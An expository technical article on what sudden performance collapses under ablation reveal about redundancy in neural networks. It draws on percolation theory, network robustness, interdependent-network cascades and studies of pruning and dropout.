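# What performance cliffs under ablation show about redundancy in neural networks

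## Ablation curves and the question a cliff raises

In an ablation experiment, a researcher switches off part of a trained neural network and measures what changes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers damage neural tissue in a controlled way to learn what it does. Silencing one chosen cell in a living brain is technically hard, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) points out. In an artificial network, a researcher can silence any unit exactly, record every consequence and undo the damage.

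An ablation curve plots a network's performance against the amount removed from it. Many of these curves stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then collapse. The collapse is called a cliff, a stretch where a small further removal causes most of the total loss in performance. Quite different arrangements can produce this shape, so a cliff alone does not show that the network had spare parts and ran out of them, though that is the natural reading.

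### Neurons, heads, layers and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights. In networks that classify images, researchers often study feature maps. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one small filter produces as it moves across the image.

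Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between token positions. The MLP contains neurons and processes each position separately.

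A layer's attention and feed-forward blocks both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that all later layers read. If *x* is the stream entering a layer, *a* the attention output and *m* the feed-forward output, the stream leaves the layer as *x* + *a* + *m*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to all the layers, so that the stream at any depth equals the input's starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. A researcher can therefore delete one head's contribution and still run the rest of the network. The effect of several deletions on the final answer is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects, because every later block computes its output from the altered stream.

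### Four choices behind every curve

A researcher must first decide whether to remove a neuron, a feature map, a head, a whole layer, or a direction (a fixed combination of many neurons' activity). The size of the effect depends heavily on this choice. In the small language model of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single readable unit changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of log-probability). The paper's explanation is that training had spread each feature over many carriers, and it recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

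Ablation code can also remove something other than what its author intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program meant to zero single heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads. The program instead zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed all its heads. On a copying task, the effects it measured for each head were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (*r* = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

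Researchers can remove parts in a random order, in a fixed order set by ranking them once at the start, or in an order recalculated by ranking the remaining parts after each removal. They use a random order to sample typical damage and a ranked order to look for the worst or mildest damage.

The experimenter must also choose a value to replace the missing activation, usually zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on another input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant average and a variation that depends on the input. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the three replacements as different doses of a single intervention.

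Last comes the score, which may be accuracy, the log-probability of the right answer, or perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for a set of parts *S*:

necessity(*S*) = 1 − (performance with *S* ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)

A score of 0 means that nothing was lost, and a score of 1 means that everything was. An ablation curve plots one minus this score as *S* grows. The order in which components are ablated, what replaces them, and the choice of score can each change the curve's shape, in some cases enough to create or hide a cliff.

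### Memorising networks and their curves

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind made cumulative ablation well known with an experiment in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They wanted to know how a network that has learned a general pattern differs from one that has memorised its training examples. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, 11-layer networks on small photographs and 50-layer networks on the large ImageNet collection. For some of the networks, they shuffled the labels on a fraction of the training images. A shuffled label follows no pattern, so a network can get it right only by memorising it.

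Morcos and colleagues then removed units or feature maps in ten random orders by clamping each to zero, and measured accuracy on the training images. Testing on new images would have been useless for networks trained on scrambled labels. Every curve started near 100 per cent and ended at chance. In between, the networks that had memorised lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, although the curves did not always match the fraction of labels shuffled exactly. They had expected memorising networks to lose accuracy sooner, reasoning that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something in use.

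The difference might have been specific to scrambled labels, so the team also trained 200 networks of identical design on the same correctly labelled photographs. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

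Later work on language models suggests the same conclusion, though with different interventions. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, injected noise into 20 models from six families. Later layers partly cancelled the noise, but less well on memorised sequences. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited weights to suppress the recitation of memorised text. The edit preserved general logical reasoning but impaired arithmetic and factual recall.

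Morcos and colleagues also tested how networks trained with dropout respond to ablation. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. They reasoned that a memorising network could cope with this by copying its information into just enough units to survive the training fraction. They trained networks with 10, 20 and 30 per cent dropout, using either true or scrambled labels. Up to the training fraction, ablation barely reduced accuracy with either kind of label. Beyond it, the networks with scrambled labels lost accuracy much faster than those with true labels, as would be expected if they had run out of copies. However, they did not look for the copies themselves, so the result supports this explanation without excluding others.

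A curve averaged over random removal orders also hides how much individual units differ in importance. In a digit classifier with 30 hidden units, Meyes and colleagues found that removing one unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 44.5.

### Cliffs in recent models

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a sharper collapse in two models that answer questions about images. As neurons were progressively masked, output first degraded and then broke down completely, at step 5 in LLaVA and at step 1,200 in InstructBLIP. The paper suggests that errors build up in the residual stream until the network can no longer correct them. The two curves have a similar shape, but a collapse after 5 steps suggests a few indispensable neurons much more strongly than one after 1,200 steps.

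This report uses "cliff" for the shape of an ablation curve, but *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses it for a contrast between layers. The paper studies OLMoE, a language model whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that picks and weights a few of them for each token. The study removed the active experts in order of routing weight, heaviest first, and reports a "redundancy cliff" at layer 15. Removing one to five experts there raised average loss by 0.082, 0.155, 0.214, 0.290 and 0.354 nats, in nearly equal steps. Layer 15 stands out because five removals raised loss by no more than 0.080 nats at any other tested layer. The average is also misleading because the effect varied widely between token positions. After seven removals at layer 15, loss had risen by less than 0.02 nats at the median position but by at least 2.6 nats at the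 worst-hit 5 per cent.

### Six units, three wirings

A toy example shows how much wiring matters. Suppose six units feed an output whose full value is 1, and a researcher removes them one at a time. In OR wiring, any one unit is enough for the full output, in AND wiring the output needs all six, and in additive wiring each unit supplies a sixth of the output.

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
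|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The OR curve stays flat until it drops at the right-hand end. The AND curve drops immediately and then stays at its minimum. The additive curve is a straight diagonal. Because the six units are interchangeable, the order of removal makes no difference yet.

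Under the OR and AND wirings, the effects of removing units one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing all six. Under OR, removing any one unit has no effect, though removing all six eliminates the output. Under AND, removing any one unit eliminates the output, so the six individual effects sum to six times the joint effect. The individual effects sum to the joint effect only in the additive case. In their digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more harm than the two single removals combined, which is a departure from additivity in the direction of OR.

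Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". They sorted the connections into AND, OR and additive groups by comparing two kinds of intervention, then removed one or two connections into the same part of the model. In the AND groups, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In the OR groups, removing one did little damage, and in the additive groups, removing a second added substantially to the damage. The connections in an OR group nearly always came from parts with the same function, while those in an AND group usually came from parts with different functions.

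Real networks combine these patterns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a small circuit in which two parts feed a third and only the third connects to the output. Applied to the toy network, this design has six OR units feeding one shared output unit. If the researcher removes the output unit first, performance falls from 1 to 0 at the first step, with all six OR units intact. If the researcher removes it last, performance holds for five removals and collapses at the sixth. The network has both a bottleneck and plentiful spares, but each curve suggests only one of them.

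Averaging over random orders is even more misleading, because the average curve declines gradually although every run ends in a sudden collapse. The function survives *k* removals only if the output unit remains, which has probability (7 − *k*)/7 for *k* up to 5. The average curve therefore falls through 6/7, 5/7, 4/7, 3/7 and 2/7 and then drops to zero, close to the diagonal that additive wiring would produce.

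Idle units make the curves even harder to interpret. If we mix the original six units with 94 that do nothing and remove all 100 in random order, performance collapses on average at about the 14th removal with AND wiring and at about the 87th with OR wiring. Both curves now have a flat stretch followed by a cliff, but in the AND case the flat stretch comes from removing idle units, not from redundancy.

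### Four explanations, and why the choice matters

Four explanations of a cliff follow from these possibilities:

- Exhausted redundancy: many parts can do the same job, and performance holds until too few of them remain.
- A few critical parts: most of what the researcher removes hardly matters, and the cliff marks the point where the removal order reaches a part that does.
- Interdependence: parts work only together, so the loss of one disables others and the damage spreads, much as a network can fall apart in percolation theory once enough of its nodes are gone.
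- Measurement: the underlying loss is gradual or artificial, and the order, the replacement value or the score gives it the shape of a cliff.

The flat part of the curve can mean that the removed parts were idle or that other parts compensated for their loss. Researchers routinely infer a part's contribution from its ablation, including when they check whether a model has really unlearned something, as Ahmad and colleagues note. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns against concluding that a part is unimportant merely because removing it had no effect.

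In GPT-2 small, three heads known as name movers help write the correct name to the output in the Mary and John example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the intact model's raw output score for the correct name is 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, about a ninth. This small change understates the heads' importance, because eight backup heads make up for their loss. Removing the backups together with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

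The backups are even harder to spot. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can match on every measurement taken on one part at a time in the intact model: the same activity, the same influence on the output, and the same zero effect when removed. Researchers can distinguish them only after removing the part that the backup covers for. If an auditor switches off a component suspected of driving a harmful behaviour and sees no change, the component could be either a dormant backup or irrelevant.

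## How networks fall apart when nodes are removed

Engineers and physicists have long studied how many routers or power stations can fail before the rest of a network breaks up. Their main tool, percolation theory, gives exact curves for how networks with several kinds of wiring break up as nodes are removed. These curves show which kinds of wiring lead to a collapse and how sharp it is.

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a cluster is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. In a large, well-connected network, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a sizeable share of all the nodes, while the others are tiny. Removing a node from the giant component also removes its links, which can cut off other nodes whose only route to the rest ran through it. The percolation threshold is the fraction of nodes remaining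 below which the giant component disappears.

### Random removal from a random graph

The simplest model is the random graph, in which every pair of *N* nodes has the same small probability *c*/*N* of being linked, so the mean degree is *c*. Suppose a researcher keeps each node with probability *p*, and let *S* be the fraction of the original nodes in the giant component afterwards.

A node belongs to the giant component if it survives and has a link to at least one other member. It survives with probability *p*. The giant component has *SN* members, and the node misses each of them with probability 1 − *c*/*N*, so it misses them all with probability (1 − *c*/*N*)^(*SN*). For large *N* this is exp(−*cS*), which gives

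*S* = *p*(1 − exp(−*cS*))

The same equation is the single-network case of a more general law in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010).

The equation always has the solution *S* = 0, so a giant component requires a second, positive solution. For small *S*, the right-hand side is close to *pcS*, and as *S* grows it bends below that line. If *pc* is greater than 1, the right-hand side starts out larger than *S* and must equal *S* at some positive value, which is the second solution. If *pc* is 1 or less, the right-hand side never rises above *S*, and zero is the only solution. The threshold is therefore *p* = 1/*c*, and the giant component lasts as long as nodes have more than one surviving neighbour on average.

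With a mean degree of 4, the threshold is one quarter, so the giant component vanishes when 75 per cent of the nodes are gone. Solving the equation at several points gives the whole curve:

| Nodes removed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant component as a share of original nodes | 98% | 87% | 65% | 40% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| Giant component as a share of surviving nodes | 98% | 97% | 92% | 80% | 64% | 31% | 0% |

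Both rows describe the same network and the same removals, and only the denominator differs. As a share of the original nodes, the giant component shrinks by about one point for each percentage point of nodes removed at the start and about two just before the threshold, which is hardly a cliff. When it is measured as a share of the remaining nodes, the curve stays flat for a long stretch and then falls steeply, losing about eight points per point removed at the end.

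### Why hubs lower the threshold

In a random graph, most nodes have a degree, or number of links, close to the average. Many real networks have hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as the power law *k*^(−γ), so very large hubs are rare but not negligible.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a threshold that covers both kinds of network. Imagine following a random link to the node at its end. A node with many links is at the end of many of them, so this procedure reaches hubs more often than picking nodes at random would. The average degree of a node reached this way is κ, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. One of its links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward on average, and a fraction *p* of those lead to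 surviving nodes. A cluster can keep growing only if *p*(κ − 1) is greater than 1, so the threshold is

*p* = 1/(κ − 1)

The derivation assumes that the wiring is random apart from the degrees and that short loops are rare. For a random graph, κ is *c* + 1, so the formula again gives 1/*c*.

Squaring the degrees gives hubs much more weight. Suppose 98 of every 100 nodes in a network have 2 links and the other two have 102. The mean degree is still 4, so the network has no more links than the random graph. But the mean squared degree is 212, which makes κ 53 and the threshold 1/52. Someone removing nodes at random would have to remove about 98 per cent of them to destroy the giant component.

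If γ is below 3, the largest hubs grow so quickly with network size that κ grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues put γ at about 2.5 for the Internet and estimated that over 99 per cent of its nodes would have to fail at random before the giant component disappeared. In his textbook *Network Science*, Barabási applies the formula to a map of 192,244 routers, where κ is 37.91, and gets 97 per cent.

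The example network survives the random loss of 97 per cent of its nodes, but it falls apart if the two hubs in every 100 nodes are removed. Those hubs hold 51 per cent of all link ends. Once they are gone, a path that reaches an ordinary node has one onward link, with only a 49 per cent chance of leading to another surviving node. Each step therefore leads on average to less than one further node, so no giant component remains.

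### Random failure and deliberate attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási made this contrast famous with an experiment in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They built two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was a random graph. They grew the other one node at a time, making each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced hubs. They then removed nodes either at random, to imitate failures, or from the highest degree down, to imitate an attack, recalculating the degrees as they went. They tracked the average shortest path between nodes and the size of the largest cluster.

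In the random graph, paths lengthened steadily as nodes were removed, at about the same rate whether the removals were random or targeted. In the hub network, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. The hub network's largest cluster shrank slowly under random removal, as single nodes dropped off, but broke up once targeted removal had taken out about 18 per cent of the nodes.

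Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in two real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random did not affect path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it, and removing about 3 per cent in this way fragmented the network. A sample of the web with 325,729 pages fragmented when the best-connected 6.7 per cent were removed.

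They report that the random graph fragments after randomly losing about 28 per cent of its nodes. That figure is doubtful, because the formula gives 75 per cent at a mean degree of 4. Albert and Barabási derive the same formula in their later review, *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*. The contrast between failure and attack in the hub network does not depend on the 28 per cent figure.

Albert and colleagues also concluded that redundant wiring, meaning several routes between any two points, does not by itself make a system tolerant of errors, though engineers often credit it for the stability of complex systems. Their two simulated networks had the same number of nodes and links, but random failures harmed only the one without hubs. The uneven distribution of links protected the hub network. Most of its nodes had few links and mattered little to the rest, and random removal nearly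 always picked one of those. A network can therefore show a flat curve under random removal even if it depends heavily on a few nodes.

Later researchers found that the contrast is real but smaller than commonly believed. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, studied scale-free networks in which many nodes have only one link. In a version resembling the Internet, deleting half the nodes at random left only about 25 per cent of the survivors in the giant component. The example with two hubs per 100 nodes has a milder form of this weakness, with 57 per cent of the survivors in the giant component after half the nodes are removed, compared with 80 per cent in a random graph with as many links. Hubs delay the giant component's disappearance, but it can hold a small share of the surviving nodes well before then. Magnien,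 Latapy and Guillaume, in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, re-derived and re-tested the basic results and judged them true and important but "much less striking than generally thought".

Part of the disagreement over whether networks are fragile is about how to measure removal. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000) calculated exactly what happens when the most connected nodes are removed first, for networks with any degree distribution. In a scale-free network with γ = 2.7, removing about 1 per cent of the nodes this way destroys the giant component, which makes the network look fragile. But the network looks robust when removal is measured by how many links the remaining nodes have, because the giant component survives until every node with more than about ten links is gone.

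Vulnerability to attack also varies widely among real networks. *Network Science* lists estimated breaking points for ten of them. Under random removal, they range from 61 per cent of nodes for a power grid to 98 per cent for a network of film actors. Under attack, an email network breaks at 4 per cent and a network of interacting proteins at 6 per cent, but the actor network doesn't break until 55 per cent and a citation network until 76 per cent.

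Other attacks may do more damage than removing nodes by degree. Finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network is computationally hard. In *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) note that an exhaustive search of a network with just 50 nodes would mean testing about 10^15 combinations. In practice researchers rely on approximations, so a smaller attack than the one they measured might also break the network.

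### Steep is not the same as a jump

In ordinary percolation the transition is continuous, so the giant component shrinks smoothly to zero as the network approaches its threshold. Near the threshold, the component's size *S* is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to a power β, called the critical exponent. For a random graph β is 1, so halving that distance halves the giant component.

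A continuous transition can look like a jump. In 2009 Achlioptas and colleagues built random graphs by choosing each new link from competing candidates, using a rule that delayed the growth of a large cluster. The giant component then appeared so abruptly in simulations that they called the effect explosive percolation and the transition discontinuous. *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous* (2010) showed, with an analytical argument and numerical calculations, that the transition is continuous but the exponent β is only about 0.0555. A network therefore has to come roughly 265,000 times closer to the threshold before its giant component halves. Simulations of ordinary size can't resolve this change, because adding a single link carries the network past most of it. Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues (2014), reviewing the episode in *Explosive Percolation*, report that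 later work settled on a continuous transition for this kind of network, with very unusual effects of network size.

Size matters for ordinary percolation too, because only an infinitely large network has a sharp threshold. In a finite network, chance differences in which nodes survive and how they are wired blur the threshold. If a researcher keeps each node with probability 0.25, the share that survives typically differs from 25 per cent by about 0.4 percentage points in a network of 10,000 nodes, but by more than 4 points in a network of 100. Different methods of locating the threshold also give different results in finite networks. In *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) removed links at random from simulated hub networks of 2,000 nodes. Two standard estimates of the threshold were 0.174 of the links surviving, where the small clusters are largest on average, and 0.331, where the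 giant component holds half the nodes.

The shape of a measured curve is not enough to determine whether a transition is continuous. That requires either a calculation or repeating the experiment on increasingly large networks to see whether the drop keeps getting steeper.

### Two networks that depend on each other

A true jump occurs when nodes need more than a connection to their own network. Power stations, for example, need instructions from a communication network whose servers need electricity. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, attribute Italy's September 2003 blackout to this kind of coupling.

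Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out the theory. Take two random graphs, A and B, with the same number of nodes, and pair each node in A with one in B at random. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network. The collapse then runs as follows:

1. An outside event disables some of the nodes in A, and their partners in B stop working.
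2. Some of A's surviving nodes have lost their connection to A's giant component. They stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. B has now lost further nodes, and because its wiring is unrelated to A's, these losses strike it at random. More of B's nodes lose their connection to B's giant component and stop, along with their partners in A.
4. The damage passes back and forth until a round in which no more nodes stop.

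Suppose both networks have a mean degree of 4 and the initial event disables 40 per cent of the nodes. A single network would keep 53 per cent of its nodes in the giant component and lose no more. The paired networks also have 53 per cent of their nodes working after the first stage, but the failures continue. According to Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, the share still working falls to 43 per cent at the second stage, 33 at the sixth, 25 at the eleventh and 11 at the fourteenth, then to zero at the fifteenth. If the initial event disables 38 per cent instead, the cascade stops with 37 per cent of the nodes still working.

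The slow middle of this cascade is typical. In *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012) simulated many such cascades and counted how many new failures each failure caused in the next round. This number started below one, because both networks were still well connected, then stayed near one for a long time as they thinned out. In the runs that ended in total collapse, it then rose above one.

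The mathematics shows why the paired networks have no gentle way down. A node now needs a link to working nodes in both networks, so the factor in brackets appears twice:

*S* = *p*(1 − exp(−*cS*))²

When *S* is small, the right-hand side is about *pc*²*S*², which is far smaller than *S*. A small working cluster therefore collapses, because too few of its members have the links they need in both networks, and a positive solution exists only above a minimum size. Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at *p* = 2.4554/*c* and the size of the working cluster at that point at 1.2564/*c*. For a mean degree of 4, the cluster still holds 31 per cent of the nodes when 38.6 per cent have been removed, and any further loss reduces it to zero.

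| Nodes removed | 0% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 39% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 98% | 76% | 65% | 55% | 54% | 40% | 9% |
| Two interdependent networks | 96% | 71% | 56% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The curve for the paired networks steepens before it drops, which is why *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) calls the transition hybrid. Interdependence produces a sudden collapse, but the curve is already falling beforehand, whereas an ablation curve often stays flat for a long stretch before it collapses.

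A jump also requires enough nodes to depend on others. In simulations by Havlin and colleagues, a pair of networks collapsed with a jump when 80 per cent of the nodes relied on a partner in the other network, but declined continuously when 10 per cent did. A single network can also collapse with a jump. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) analyses a network in which some nodes form pairs, and each member of a pair fails if the other does. According to the paper's formula, a network with a mean degree of 4 declines continuously if fewer than half of its nodes belong to a pair and collapses with a jump if more than half do. If every node in such a network belongs to a pair, the collapse comes after the random loss of only 22 per cent of the nodes. Larger groups make a jump more likely.

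Hubs protect a single network against random failure, but they make paired networks more vulnerable to it when every node depends on a partner in the other network. A hub's partner may have only one or two links, so it can easily become disconnected and cause the hub to fail. Buldyrev and colleagues found that among paired networks with the same mean degree, those with more unequal degrees collapsed after less random damage.

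An abrupt collapse can look gradual when results are averaged over many runs. In finite paired networks, Buldyrev and colleagues found a range of initial damage in which some runs collapse completely and others survive, so the average curve slopes through this range. The range narrows in proportion to 1/√*N* as the networks grow.

### What these models count as working

All these results assume, as Artime and colleagues make explicit, that a system must at least be connected as a whole to function. The size of the giant component is therefore used as a measure of performance. They add that researchers disagree on how to measure a network's health and on how small the largest cluster must be before the system counts as broken. Published studies have used cut-offs of 1, 10, 18 and 80 per cent of the original size.

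A node often needs more than a connection to work, but these models count any connected node as fully working, even if the only route to it is a long detour that may be too slow or too crowded to use. Albert and Barabási acknowledge that robustness nearly always depends on a network's dynamics, meaning how its nodes affect one another over time, and that their analysis covers only the wiring.

Cachero simulated how activity spreads from a single node through a network in which each node switches on once at least 22 per cent of its neighbours are on. In an intact hub network, activity reached 0.28 per cent of the nodes on average. Hubs blocked the spread because they have so many neighbours that one active neighbour cannot switch them on. When he deleted the best-connected tenth of the nodes, activity reached 18.7 per cent. When he left every node and link in place and only made the hubs easy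 to switch on, it reached 95 per cent. The wiring was unchanged in that last case, so the size of the giant component could not have predicted the increase. A transformer can likewise stay connected but work poorly, since deleting one attention head can badly disrupt the output while every other head still reads from and writes to the residual stream.

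## The case for distributed redundancy

The strongest form of the view that a cliff marks exhausted redundancy holds that a trained network spreads each ability over many parts, and that any large enough collection of them can supply it. If so, performance should stay flat for a long stretch as parts are removed at random, and different random removals should give nearly the same curve. The cliff should come later in networks with more spare capacity and earlier on harder tasks.

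### Random subsets of a layer

Early support came from *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023), a study of ResNet50, an ImageNet-trained image classifier whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. The researchers kept a random 20 per cent of those neurons and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the neurons' activity, to sort small photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was within 5 per cent of that of a probe trained on the whole layer. Different random picks gave almost the same accuracy, so the useful information must be spread through the layer. When the researchers narrowed the layer and retrained the network, the redundancy fell substantially.

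The share of the layer that is spare depends on the task. While keeping a probe at 90 per cent of its full-layer accuracy, Nanda and colleagues could discard 90 per cent of the neurons for the ten-class photographs, 50 per cent for a similar set with 100 classes, and 20 per cent for a set with 102 kinds of flower.

These figures probably overstate how many neurons the network itself could lose and still work, because the team trained a new probe for every subset. The remaining neurons still hold the information, but the network's own output layer was trained on all 2,048 and might not work with only a fifth of them. An ablation curve tests that original output layer on the neurons that remain.

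### Pruning to the last 1 per cent

Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) found the most dramatic cliff in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the handwritten Japanese characters of KMNIST. The intact networks reached 97.0 and 99.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 86.1 and 92.5 per cent on KMNIST. The researchers then removed the links with the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and retrained the network after each step.

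The networks lost little accuracy until about 98 per cent of their links were gone. On MNIST, the fully connected network's accuracy collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the links remained. Each step removed about 0.02 per cent of the original links, so the collapse spanned roughly the last 50 of 5,000 steps. On KMNIST, the harder task, accuracy began to fall earlier and collapsed when about 1.2 per cent of the links remained.

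Pesce and colleagues interpret the collapse as a continuous phase transition like the one in percolation. Near the collapse, they fitted accuracy to a power of the distance from a critical share of links. They did the same for prediction entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its guesses over the ten classes. The fitted exponents were broadly similar, which they take as a sign that one law governs all the networks. The evidence for such a general claim is thin. They tested only four combinations of network and dataset, and the data for one, the fully connected network on KMNIST, were too noisy for a reliable exponent. Both networks are also small, and establishing a phase transition would require testing a series of larger ones.

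Retraining is a more serious problem for the redundancy reading. Retraining after each step could teach the surviving links to do the work of the ones just removed, so the curve measures what a shrinking network can relearn rather than how much spare capacity the trained network already had. Pesce and colleagues report that without retraining, performance degrades rapidly and the critical behaviour is obscured.

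Another of their measurements weakens this objection. When they compared the surviving weights 100 steps apart, they found little change until near the collapse, when the weights reorganised strongly, most of all in the final layer. Until then, each step needed little relearning. But small adjustments can add up over thousands of steps, and the rapid decline without retraining suggests they did.

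The removal order also favours a flat curve, because many of the links with the smallest weights may have been idle.

A rewiring test gives better evidence that links are interchangeable. Pesce and colleagues took a pruned network, picked pairs of links and swapped their endpoints. This scrambles the wiring but leaves every neuron with the same number of links. They trained the rewired network from the original network's initial weights, and it learned, though less well than the original model. Networks with the same number of links, chosen entirely at random, could not be trained.

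As the distributed view predicts, the network did not need one particular set of links. But the number of links was not all that mattered, since the random networks had just as many. Percolation theory suggests a reason. In layers of 100 neurons, keeping a random 1 per cent of the links leaves each neuron with one outgoing link on average, which is about the point where paths through a network disappear. If pruning concentrates the links on fewer neurons, each of those keeps several, and paths survive. The test does not check this explanation. Like the main experiment, it concerns what a network can learn after the damage.

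### Removing neurons without retraining

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, avoided both problems by removing neurons at random and not retraining. They trained networks on MNIST at different dropout rates, then switched off a share of the hidden neurons at random and scaled up the activity of the rest to keep the average signal constant. They averaged the results over 20 training runs, with 100 random removals for each trained network.

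They located the collapse by varying the number of training images. Networks trained on more images had a lower loss when few neurons were removed, as expected, but a higher loss when many were removed. The switch came when they had removed 60 per cent of the neurons from networks trained with 10 per cent dropout, and 73, 77, 81 and 83 per cent from those trained with 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent dropout respectively.

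These thresholds are percentages of neurons, which makes them look much lower than the 98 per cent of links that Pesce and colleagues removed. A link between two hidden layers survives only if the neurons at both ends do. Removing 60 per cent of the neurons therefore removes 84 per cent of those links, and removing 83 per cent removes 97 per cent.

The effect of dropout is good evidence for exhausted redundancy. The networks trained with more dropout withstood more damage, as we would expect if dropout had given them more spares. But nobody looked for the spares directly, either in this work or in the dropout experiments of Morcos and colleagues.

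The kind of collapse is less clear. Accuracy fell too gradually for Pan and colleagues to locate the threshold, so they used the loss instead. They argue that the transition resembles a Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition, a type known from thin magnetic and superfluid films, rather than the ordinary continuous kind that Pesce and colleagues propose. But the two forms fit their data about equally badly. On a measure of misfit where a good fit scores about 1, they scored 26.6 and 27.4 at the lowest dropout rate and 188 and 181 at the highest.

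### Performance fails before connection does

If these collapses were percolation in the literal sense, they would come when the surviving neurons no longer joined the input to the output. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, worked out when that happens. Take a network with *L* hidden layers of *W* neurons each, where every neuron links to every neuron in the next layer, and remove each hidden neuron with probability *p*. The removals cut every path only if they empty a whole layer. A given layer loses all its neurons with probability *p*^*W*, so the chance that some path survives is

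(1 − *p*^*W*)^*L*

For five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of removing each neuron | 90% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a path survives | over 99.9% | 97% | 78% | 49% | 10% |

This is a flat stretch followed by a cliff, and it occurs only because the spare routes run out. Devlin and Sanders also prove that the critical width grows only with the logarithm of the depth. In very deep networks, a path almost certainly survives if width grows faster than that, and almost certainly none survives if width grows more slowly.

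They prove that if dropout leaves no path intact during training, the output cannot depend on the input, and that in networks without biases (the constants added to each neuron's sum) the weights receive no update. Very deep, narrow networks would therefore need enormous numbers of training steps under dropout. They leave open whether practical networks are deep and narrow enough for this to matter. The formula suggests that most are not. In a network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, removing about 99.5 per cent of the neurons would give only an even chance of cutting every path.

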